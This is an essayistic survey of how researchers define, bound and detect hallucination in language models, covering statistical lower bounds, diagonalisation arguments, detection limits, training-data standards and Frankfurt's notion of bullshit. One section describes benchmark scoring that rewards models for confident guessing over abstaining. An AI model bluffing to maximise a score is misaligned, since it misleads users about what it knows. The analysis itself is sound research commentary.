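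The model that always says "I don't know" avoids errors by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination in general. They use Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, in which a statement is a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. They show that a model with any tendency to produce statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They were looking for probabilistic properties of a model that imply hallucination "independent of its internal mechanics", and that tendency depends only on the model's output distribution and its training data.

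The result assumes that facts are rare among all possible statements and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be a fact. If both assumptions hold, most new statements a model makes are false. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums. A model that has learned to add can write correct sums it has never seen, so its new sums are much more likely to be true than random ones.

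### Whether the output distribution is an internal state

Of the four quantities in the general bound, the error rate, the classifier's mistakes and δ depend on p̂, while the ratio |V|/|E| depends only on the reference. If p̂ were an internal state, these results would be about the model's internals.

The probability of an output is a fact about what the model would write and how often, even when measuring it requires access to the network. For a birthday, repeating the question a few thousand times would give a rough idea of whether a date's probability is above 1/364. The probability of any particular page of text is far too small to estimate this way, so a researcher would calculate it from the scores the network computes for each token, which most users can't access. Networks with different weights can still share an output distribution, and therefore all three quantities. The weights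 do determine the distribution, but that alone doesn't make it an internal state, since the weights and the random draws together also determine each output, which nobody considers an internal state.

The definition also does not depend on the distribution. If the model replies "1 January" about someone born in October, the reply is in E whether the model gives it a probability of 1/365 or 1. The distribution is needed to say how often such replies occur, and the training history to explain why. A process-based definition would need a further rule, such as one that counts the reply as a hallucination if it comes from the 1/365 model but as something else if it comes from the other model.

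Kalai and colleagues mention one kind of error that can't be identified from the prompt and reply alone. For example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Examining the model would not settle whether the reply is an error, because the missing fact is what the user meant.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. They state the result in terms of a test-taker's beliefs, saying that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever those beliefs are. Because the result holds for any beliefs, it doesn't depend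 on whether a language model has them. On birthday questions, a program that picked dates at random would, on average, outscore one that always abstained.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The 2026 version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained.

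Their remedy is for the question itself to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.75.

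Kalai and colleagues tried this on four commercial models using a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have had a reason not to use it. When the penalties were stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better, but finding out how much of the guessing in existing models is due to scoring would require training otherwise similar models under different rules.

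Kalai and colleagues count a false guess as a hallucination even if scoring encouraged it, whereas Liu and colleagues' scheme treats it as a separate "incentive error".

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion from a stricter definition. They represent the truth as a function, f, that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input. They require both f and the model to be computable, meaning that some program could produce their outputs. Every actual language model is computable.

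The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all the possible questions. Then construct f so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. With yes-or-no questions, the start of the list might look like this:

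| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer, f | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues extend this to infinitely many errors per model by making f's answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. This requires more than two possible answers. They can apply the same construction to any single model by listing only that model and its stages of training.

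The theorem establishes that for every model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong. This is close to the familiar fact that no single program computes every function, and it depends little on what "hallucination" means. A pocket calculator also hallucinates in this sense, because there is a function it gets wrong. For the Nobel question, one could choose an f whose correct answer differs from the model's, but the theorem does not imply that the model is wrong about the actual winner.

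Some other results follow almost directly from the definition. If f's output is "Jon Fosse", then "It was Jon Fosse" and "I don't know" are both hallucinations, since there is only one correct output. Yet Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which doesn't follow from their formal definition unless they exempt abstentions.

The two papers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable mainly because they disagree about whether abstentions count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They say it never hallucinates, and OpenAI's summary of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition,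 the program hallucinates whenever it abstains on a question that has an answer. If abstentions are exempt, Xu and colleagues can still show that the program hallucinates with respect to some f, but that f may be one on which 3 + 8 is not 11. Both sides could agree about everything the program outputs, and neither needs to look inside it.

The theorem does have consequences for real tasks that exceed a model's computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of length n made from two characters. The number of strings doubles each time n increases by one and passes a billion at n = 30, so a model with too little time will fail for large n. If it stops halfway, its output may contain nothing false, and would then count as a hallucination only because the definition requires an exact match. A wrong "yes" to a hard logic problem is a better example, because it is a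 false claim.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs, so that paraphrases count as correct, and prove that there is still a ground truth for which every model fails on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that good enough training can make the probability of a failure as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 10,000 characters correctly and every longer one incorrectly. It fails on infinitely many inputs, but if only one question in a million is that long, users will rarely see a failure.

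The positive result is limited because Suzuki and colleagues make no assumptions about the structure of the truth, so the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. "Enough" data must therefore cover nearly every question anyone is likely to ask, and no such data exist for birthdays. Still, their main point seems right. A model invents a birthday because of missing data or its training method, not because of diagonalisation. Surveys have sometimes overstated the theorem's practical importance. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes it to show that developers should aim to manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them. That may be good advice, but it needs support from evidence about actual errors.

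### Learning the boundary from one side

Even when a definition settles which outputs are hallucinations, it may be impossible to build a detector for them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a detector that learns only from correct examples. It represents the truth as a set of statements, K, and everything the model can output as a set, G. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector is given a list of candidates for K and then the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can check whether a given statement is in G. After each example it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

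The set-up comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages. Gold's learner sees sentences from an unknown language and must eventually settle on the right language from a list of candidates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is possible for a list of candidates if and only if Gold's task is possible for that list, and for most lists both are impossible.

In the simple direction of the proof, a learner that has identified K can search the possible statements for one that is in G but not in K. For the other direction, suppose we have a working detector and want to identify K. We can discard every candidate that lacks a statement we have seen. This doesn't remove candidates that are too large, because a set that contains K plus some false statements is never ruled out by a true example. So we treat each remaining candidate as a language model's output and run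 the detector on it. The detector will eventually flag the ones that contain falsehoods, and we choose the first candidate on the list that it doesn't flag.

To illustrate the difficulty, Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as candidates for K. If K is the even numbers, no example will ever rule out the set of all whole numbers. A detector does exist for this list, contrary to what they state, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually settles on the number whose multiples make up K, which identifies K. The theorem does not depend on this example.

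Suppose that tickets are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that either only tickets 1 to n are valid, for some unknown n, or every ticket is, and that a model calls every ticket valid. We show a detector only valid tickets, and every valid ticket must eventually appear. We start by showing ticket 1 repeatedly. If we did this forever, ticket 1 would be the only valid ticket and the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, we switch to ticket 2 and repeat it until the detector reports a hallucination again, then do the same with ticket 3, and so on. Continuing this way shows every ticket, so all of them are valid and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. Any detector that works whenever the number of valid tickets is finite can therefore be made to fail when every ticket is valid.

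Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector eventually sees every ticket with a label, valid or invalid, it can report no hallucination until it sees an invalid ticket that the model calls valid. If such a ticket exists, the detector will see it after some finite time. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every list of candidates. The success is modest, though, because the detector only matches labelled errors against the model's outputs, and it may be wrong for an arbitrarily long time without any sign of it.

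Labels can sometimes be obtained without experts. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with a guess at K that is much too large. Random samples from this guess are almost certainly false, so the algorithm can use them as negative examples to shrink the guess. Random birthdays could serve the same purpose, since 364 out of 365 are wrong. This would fail with the tickets, because we have no reason to think that most of them are invalid.

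The tickets show a general difficulty with anything defined by contrast. "Not in K" is a clear condition, since every ticket either meets it or doesn't. But someone who sees only members of K may never learn where K ends. This limits detection but gives us no reason to change the definition.

Adding internal states to the definition would not help by itself either. The detector can already determine anything about what the model outputs, but it lacks information about the truth. Activations would be useful only if they carried some of that information and the detector could learn to read it. Karbasi and colleagues mention a detector by Azaria and Mitchell that does read internal states, and it was trained on sentences that people had labelled correct or incorrect.

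Producing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. In the same setting, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if K is infinite, a generator can always learn, from correct examples alone, to produce new statements that are all true. This is compatible with the lower bound of Kalai and colleagues, for whom generating is harder than classifying, because the two results differ in how much the generator has to cover. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) points out that the 2024 algorithm may produce only a vanishingly small fraction of the true statements, whereas a calibrated model makes errors because it has to spread its probability much more widely.

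### Why one answer went wrong

All of these results concern rates, or whether a model ever makes an error. We can work out from the birthday bound that a model will give the wrong birthday for roughly 200 of the 1,000 people, but not why it gave a particular person a birthday in March. Even the general explanation, that the model lacks the information, may not apply to a given error.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, collected errors that often don't come from missing knowledge. In one example, a question describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" even though it can correctly say who formulated the theory. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, each with a decisive fact that excluded one of the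 two, and also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across eight model configurations, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the question offered just the two names. For many of these errors, the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

They suggest that a frequent association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, outweighs the decisive detail. This explanation fits the results, but they observed only the models' answers and describe their account of competing associations as a conceptual interpretation. A model could also give the same wrong name because it failed to process the word "not" or because of chance in token sampling. In the bound of Kalai and colleagues, "Albert Einstein" is an element of E in each case and adds to the error rate in the same way.

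## Training data as the standard

A definition based on the facts treats a false answer the same way whether the model learned it from a web page or made it up. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating the two cases. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input, and it treats factuality as a separate matter. It keeps the older labels but redefines an "extrinsic" hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

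Most of their examples concern the Summer Olympics:

| Situation | Reply | True? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose training data end in September 2023 gets a question in late 2024 about the latest Games | Tokyo, 2021 | No | No |
| A model gets the same question | Cape Town | No | Yes, extrinsic |
| A document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they were according to the document | Paris | Yes | Yes, intrinsic |
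| The user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | A description of its collection of novels | No | Yes, extrinsic |

On this view, the three models that named Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate no longer fall into the same category. The one that learned from a mistaken web page did not hallucinate. The one that names Jon Fosse when the question is reworded presumably did, because its training data included the right answer. The model whose data contained only speculation about the winner is harder to classify. It probably hallucinated, because nothing in its data reported that Murakami had won, but an article calling him the certain winner might count as some support.

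### Why a learned falsehood does not count

Suppose a model repeats the folk belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, would mark this wrong, since its reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. Bang and colleagues agree that such errors are undesirable, but they attribute them to noisy training data, which the model has learned accurately. They therefore classify TruthfulQA as a test of factuality rather than hallucination. They also don't count controversial claims as hallucinations if the training data contain evidence for them.

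The practical argument for separating hallucination from outdated knowledge is that the two problems need different remedies. Abstaining when it lacks an answer makes a model hallucinate less but doesn't update its knowledge, which takes new data or a search tool. A developer with a single error rate can't tell which problem to work on. This seems a good argument for reporting two rates. It is a weaker argument for calling only one of them hallucination, because a user who needs to know where the last Olympics took place is misinformed by the outdated answer "Tokyo" as well as by the invented answer "Cape Town".

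The other reason for separating hallucination from factuality is that measuring factuality requires someone to decide what is true, which Bang and colleagues point out can be difficult and even controversial. For hallucination, they say, the standard can be "defined internally with respect to the model". They cite two surveys in support of the separation. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fits well, since it defines the factuality issue as the probability that a model produces content inconsistent with established facts. The 2023 version of *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues) is less clear. It calls hallucinations "factually false statements", which is the usage that Bang and colleagues reject, but elsewhere it lists faulty training data and hallucinations as separate causes of unreliable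 answers. It also says that accurate references for checking facts are costly to maintain and go out of date, which supports the point that deciding what is true can be difficult.

"Internally" is a confusing word here, because the training data are not an internal state. They are documents the developer used to train the model, and the finished model may have retained very little of any one of them. The view gives evaluators a fixed collection to check, so they can find out whether a document took one side of a historical controversy without settling the controversy themselves. They still have to judge whether the document supports a particular reply, and human annotators often disagree about that even when the source is a single news article.

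### Wikipedia as a stand-in

The obvious way to apply the definition would be to search a model's training data for each claim. Most developers don't publish those data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia, on the assumption that almost every developer has included it. They devised three tests of extrinsic hallucination:

- PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages, from well-known topics to obscure ones. One of them is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The answers should be in the training data, so an abstention counts as a "false refusal".
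- LongWiki consists of 250 questions that need at least a paragraph. One language model splits each reply into claims and then checks them against passages from Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal consists of nearly 10,000 questions about made-up animals, plants, medicines, businesses and so on. The right response is to abstain or to reject the premise.

A language model writes new questions for each evaluation, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the test. Bang and colleagues ran the tests on 13 models, most of them from 2024. Three of these show how much the results vary:

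| Model | Abstained on short questions | Wrong when it answered them | Claims supported in long replies | Accepted made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o answered 52.6% of the short questions correctly, more than any other model, while Llama-3.1-405B answered 31.6% correctly. But Llama was wrong less often when it did answer, and GPT-4o was about six times as likely as Llama to go along with a question about something that doesn't exist. GPT-4o hallucinated less than Llama only in the long replies.

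These are useful measurements, but it is doubtful that they measure what the definition describes. PreciseWikiQA compares replies with an answer key, just as a factuality test would. Bang and colleagues say that SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark that draws about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia, could serve as an approximate hallucination test if its scores were reinterpreted, and that it ranks models similarly. The tests avoid questions about recent events, where an outdated answer would be false without being a hallucination. They don't deliberately test the other disputed case, in which a model repeats an error from its training data. If a model learned a wrong answer from a website other than Wikipedia, PreciseWikiQA would record a hallucination even though the answer isn't one under the definition. LongWiki can similarly penalize a model for a true detail it learned from a newspaper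 archive if the retrieved Wikipedia passages don't mention it.

Later work has adopted both the distinction and the stand-in. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three small models, partly with the *HalluLens* tasks, and found that the measures were often only weakly related to hallucination. The paper describes an extrinsic hallucination as a claim unsupported by knowledge the model is "expected" to have encountered in training. This wording matches the tests better, but it changes the standard from what was in a model's training data to a judgment about what models of its kind should have encountered. That judgment can be the same for a model whose developer left Wikipedia out of the training data.

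### Tracing errors back to the data

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, did search training data, though to explain hallucinations and not to define them. Their definition is the more common one, a mismatch with established knowledge or with the context the user provided. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts in nine areas, including summaries, biographies and computer code. They then took samples of the errors and sorted them by what the training data contained:

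| Type | In the training data | Example | Would *HalluLens* count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | A model names the wrong college for a US senator, although the data include the right one | Yes, unless the data also support the wrong college |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact that loses its meaning out of context | A program imports a package whose name occurs in the data but not in the official index | No, if the occurrence counts as support |
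| C | Neither | A model describes a meeting between two historical figures whose dates are missing from the data | Yes |

A false statement can match some of a model's training data and contradict other parts of it. For example, a collection of web pages might include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya.

The causes differed by area. When models gave senators the wrong college, the training text often included a Wikipedia article with the right one. For the historical meetings, the researchers chose pairs of people whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and examined 100 false accounts from each of three models. The names in a pair rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied these meetings.

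With code, the invented names did often appear in the data. Ravichander and colleagues checked each package that the models' Python programs imported against the official index, then searched large collections of web text for the names missing from the index. They found 28 of 73 missing names (38%) for OLMo and 21 of 29 (72%) for Llama-3-70B. These samples are small, and of the eight models compared, only OLMo had publicly available training data. For the others, the researchers searched public collections that might resemble what the developers had used.

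These matches don't establish that the training data taught the models falsehoods. When the researchers read some of the matching documents, they found names of files in someone's own project, functions inside other packages, and parts of programs in other languages. One of the names OLMo imported was "your_project_directory", which is plainly a placeholder, and someone who uses it in a tutorial isn't claiming that anyone can install it. Another name on the list, "rest_framework", is the correct one to import, although the index lists the package as "djangorestframework", so a program that uses it may work. A search can establish that some words occurred in the data, but someone has to interpret the passage to decide whether it supports what the model wrote.

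Finding a model's error in its training data also does not explain the error. The model may produce a false name that occurs in the data without having learned it there. Ravichander and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

### What it takes to agree with the training data

Under Bang and colleagues' rule for contradictory data, output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This is very permissive. If the training data includes one conspiracy site with the claim that Obama was born in Kenya, a model that repeats the claim hasn't hallucinated. A developer could also reduce the number of hallucinations by adding false text to the data. One could tighten the rule by requiring support from most sources, or from the reliable ones, but then someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and the view loses much of its advantage over a factual standard.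 Liu and colleagues' conflict policy requires the same decision, but the evaluator has to state it.

The word "inconsistent" is also ambiguous. Output might be inconsistent with the data because it contradicts them or because they don't support it. Contradiction is too narrow, since a description of the Storyhouse bookshop probably doesn't contradict anything in a model's training data. So the definition has to mean lack of support, at least for cases like this one. But many true statements have no direct support. Before researchers thought to ask, probably no document stated that Nietzsche and Watt never met, but a model can infer it because Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844. Ravichander and colleagues allow for such inferences when they sort errors about historical meetings, treating the correct answer as available if the data include both people's dates.

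A defender could reply that the training data support whatever follows from them. This would require a weaker notion of "follows" than that of classical logic, in which, as van Deemter pointed out, everything follows from contradictory data. Even a weaker notion would cover only deduction, while much of what people want from these systems is inductive conclusions, which go beyond the evidence and might be wrong.

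### Results that should be new

This matters most in science, where the best output may be something no training document contains. In a study of image generators, Aithal, Maini and colleagues defined hallucinations as outputs that deviate from the distribution of the training data, and proposed filtering them out. That is reasonable for a picture of a six-fingered hand. But scientists who applied the same filter to a model used for research could lose discoveries along with mistakes, because both can be unlike anything in the data.

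AlphaFold 3, for example, is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. It learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Abramson, Adler and colleagues, who introduced the system in 2024, warned that it might invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The archive usually lacks coordinates for those parts because experiments can't determine them, so an invented structure need not contradict any of the training data. A correct prediction for a newly discovered protein is also missing from the archive. Both predictions may look like typical entries, but the invented structure is a mistake because it doesn't match the actual protein.

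In 1988, the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena. For example, scientists use thermometer readings, which are data, as evidence for the melting point of lead, which is a phenomenon, knowing that some readings may be inaccurate. A good theory should get the melting point right even if it disagrees with some readings. By the same reasoning, scientists should judge a model's output against the thing they are studying, not the records the model learned from.

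Meteorologists are in a similar position, since tomorrow's weather can't be in anyone's training data. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and their team asked what a hallucination would look like in forecasts from GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and whether the usual scores would reveal it. They compared a year of its forecasts with two sets from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, tracking kinetic energy at the height of the jet stream, where tiny errors quickly grow into large changes in the weather. This checks whether the simulated atmosphere behaves like a real one, which resemblance to old weather maps would not guarantee.

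How far an output departs from the training data is also a poor guide to how much harm an error does. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure. If it predicts a helix that the protein doesn't have and gives it a low score, a biologist can disregard it. If the same helix gets a high score, a laboratory might waste months on it. The two predictions are equally wrong and equally far from the training data, but only the first comes with a warning to researchers.

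Scientists have most reason to fear errors that mislead them and that nobody could have anticipated, but it seems better to call these the more damaging hallucinations than to reserve the word for them. Under that narrower definition, an AlphaFold prediction would stop being a hallucination once biologists learned where AlphaFold tends to invent structure, though neither the prediction nor the protein had changed. AlphaFold's confidence scores come from its internal representations, so internal states are useful for detecting hallucinations, but an invented helix is wrong whatever its score.

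This criticism is aimed most directly at definitions like that of Aithal and colleagues. It has less force against the tests in *HalluLens*, which cover facts that someone has already written down, such as who relieved General MacArthur, so a model has nothing new to discover. However, the *HalluLens* definition is broader than its tests because it is meant to cover language models in general, which researchers also use to propose hypotheses.

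### Whether training history is part of the process

A mixed definition could judge outputs against the world and still distinguish inherited errors from invented ones. It could count an output as a hallucination if the output misrepresents the world and the error did not come from the training data. If the Protein Data Bank contained a faulty structure and AlphaFold reproduced it, the error would be inherited, so the output would not be a hallucination. Whether this definition is process-based depends on what "come from" means.

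As Bang and colleagues state it, their definition compares only texts, namely the model's output and its training data. Two models trained on different documents can therefore give the same false reply and only one of them will have hallucinated, even if their weights are identical. The definition depends on the model's training history as well as its output, but not on its internal state or how it produced the reply.

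Comparing texts doesn't capture what was appealing about the view. Take the model whose training text included a page wrongly reporting Murakami's victory. Suppose the page had no lasting effect on the weights, and the model named Murakami only because articles about the prize mention him so often. The reply then agrees with the page by coincidence. Under the *HalluLens* definition it is still not a hallucination, although the model was guessing and not repeating what it had learned. To exempt only the replies that a model took from a false source, the definition would have to require that the source caused the reply, which is a condition on how the output was produced.

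Even so, a developer might be able to check it without looking at activations, by training the model again without the page and seeing whether it still named Murakami. For a large model this would take an impractical amount of computation, and other pages with the same mistake could hide the effect. Ravichander and colleagues mention influence functions, which need less computation and estimate how much particular training documents contributed to an output. These calculations do use the model's weights, and they require access to the training documents.

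## Indifference to truth as the defining feature

Some critics see the fault in how a language model produces all of its text, rather than in the source of any one error. They argue that nothing in the process aims at truth, so a model that wrongly names Haruki Murakami as the Nobel laureate is doing the same thing as one that correctly names Jon Fosse. If they are right, both answers come from the same defective process, and readers notice the defect only when the answer is false.

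### The claim that everything is a hallucination

The popular version of this view calls everything a language model generates a hallucination. The blogger Tante, whom de Vries quotes, takes this position and adds that some of the output "might accidentally be true". The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in a college newspaper, argues that models always make things up, and that most of what they make up happens to be true. *What are AI hallucinations?* (Furze, 2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender starts from the same premise but prefers the term "undesirable output" to "hallucination", because the difference between a true answer and an invented one exists only for the people reading it.

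The premise is correct at one level of description, since the same token-by-token process produces true and false sentences. But it doesn't follow that the true sentences are true by accident. The model in the birthday example got 800 dates right because it had learned them in training. A critic could reply that the model follows its training text rather than the facts, and would have reproduced wrong dates just as readily. That is true, but it is also true of a person who learned the birthdays from an almanac.

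Widening "hallucination" to cover accurate output also leaves no separate word for the errors. A chatbot might give a lawyer six citations, two of them to cases that don't exist. If all six are hallucinations, she needs another word for what is wrong with those two, and the question of how to define it comes up again.

### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

The philosophical version replaces "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the sense used by Frankfurt (1988) in *On bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986. In one of his examples, Fania Pascal, who had had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes the complaint to be that Pascal described her feeling without trying to get the description right. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad.

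For Frankfurt, this indifference to how things really are is the essence of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. What he says can still be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is faulty only because of how it was made. Bullshit is therefore like the pupil's copied answer, which can be correct, and unlike 7 × 8 = 54, which is wrong however the pupil reached it. Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter hides his indifference, because he wants his audience to think he is trying to describe the world.

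In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this account to language models. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they must come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing text. True sentences are often convincing, so such a system, like a human bullshitter, may be right more often than chance.

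The case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Training selects for text that resembles human speech, which gives the model a function, and some philosophers connect such functions with intentions. One could also follow Daniel Dennett and attribute goals to a system whenever that helps predict its behaviour. Hicks and colleagues suggest that, on either approach, the model's goal would be to seem like a speaker with beliefs, which would mislead people about what it is doing. They acknowledge that this argument depends on controversial views about minds.

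They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a process that normally works has gone wrong. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, gives the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. His eyes usually connect him with the world, but this time they fail. They argue that a chatbot never tries to represent the world, so its false sentences are not failed attempts to do so. They also worry that the word encourages the wrong remedies, such as connecting a model to better sources as if it had misperceived something. The systems of 2023 often sent those sources the wrong query or misread the reply.

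The first half of Hicks and colleagues' argument, that ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey truths, applies equally to a pocket calculator displaying 56 for 7 × 8. Hardly anyone would call that bullshit, because engineers built the calculator to give correct results. Hicks and colleagues see a similar problem with rocks, which can't care about truth either, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech. But a calculator that reads its answers aloud also produces something like speech. The argument therefore depends on its second half, that developers designed language models to be convincing rather than accurate. That is a claim about training history, and it may be true of only some models.

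### Judging the product

Cohen objected to Frankfurt's account in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), long before anyone applied it to chatbots. He distinguishes definitions centred on the activity, such as Frankfurt's, in which something is bullshit because a bullshitter produced it, from definitions centred on the output, in which the producer's state of mind is irrelevant. Cohen argues that indifference to truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for the second kind of bullshit. An honest student who believes and repeats what she read in a bullshitter's book is still saying bullshit, and someone who doesn't care about the truth may happen to say something sensible.

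Cohen was mainly interested in academic writing that nobody can make clear. His test is to add or remove a "not". If the text seems just as plausible either way, readers haven't grasped any claim in it. Few hallucinations are bullshit in this sense. The sentence "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" is clear, and adding a "not" turns it into a different, correct claim. According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to define "clear", and that a text may seem obscure only because it is original, so judging the output alone can still be difficult.

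The distinction between the two kinds of definition also applies to language models. Cohen came to think that he and Frankfurt were describing different things, both of which people call bullshit. Similarly, Hicks and colleagues could be right that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth while Liu and colleagues are right that a hallucination is an output containing a false claim. The first claim would describe an activity and the second would classify its results. They conflict only if indifference is supposed to explain what is wrong with the false outputs in particular, and it can't do that if the true outputs are produced with the same indifference.

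Cohen also recommends criticizing the product, "which is visible", rather than the process, which isn't. With human authors this is partly a matter of courtesy, since accusing them of indifference may be unfair. The argument is weaker for language models, because a developer can record every activation behind a reply. It also concerns what critics have good evidence for, so it bears more on detection than on definition.

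### Three objections to the process account

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they think an output-based account explains this better. In *Output first*, a talk on the dispute, Wyatt sets out three reasons they give.

Developers fine-tune many models for correctness, and those models appear to track the truth to some extent, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Some of their replies can still count as bullshit on an output-based account, because the replies are false, illogical or shallow.

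Hicks and colleagues partly explain how a model could be accurate yet indifferent to truth when they write that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. Frankfurt explains it better in his essay, where he says that the bullshitter ignores the facts except where they bear on getting away with what he says. If human graders check a model's answers during training, the model often has to be correct to get away with an answer, so it could become quite accurate without any concern for truth as such.

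This defence has an awkward consequence, though. A quiz contestant who cares only about the prize money might study for months, answer from what she has learned and say "pass" when she doesn't know. She values truth only as a means to winning the money, but it would be strange to call her answers bullshit. Defining indifference by ultimate motives would make her a bullshitter. She isn't one if indifference instead means that the facts don't guide what she says, but then neither is a model whose training had a similar effect.

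The second reason is that the comparison treats models too much like people. A human bullshitter ignores the truth but could care about it, while it is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything. Hicks and colleagues claim nearly the opposite in Scientific American, recommending "bullshit" partly because "hallucination" makes chatbots seem human. Both words come from human psychology, so neither side gains much from this argument.

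The third reason is that the process account counts good and bad answers alike as bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT supplies a list of five articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews the draft of a paper and finds flaws that its author had missed. It would be natural to call only the list bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues have to call the review bullshit too. They openly accept this consequence of their view, holding in their 2024 arguments that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true. Slater and Humphries returned to the topic in a two-page piece, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"* (2025).

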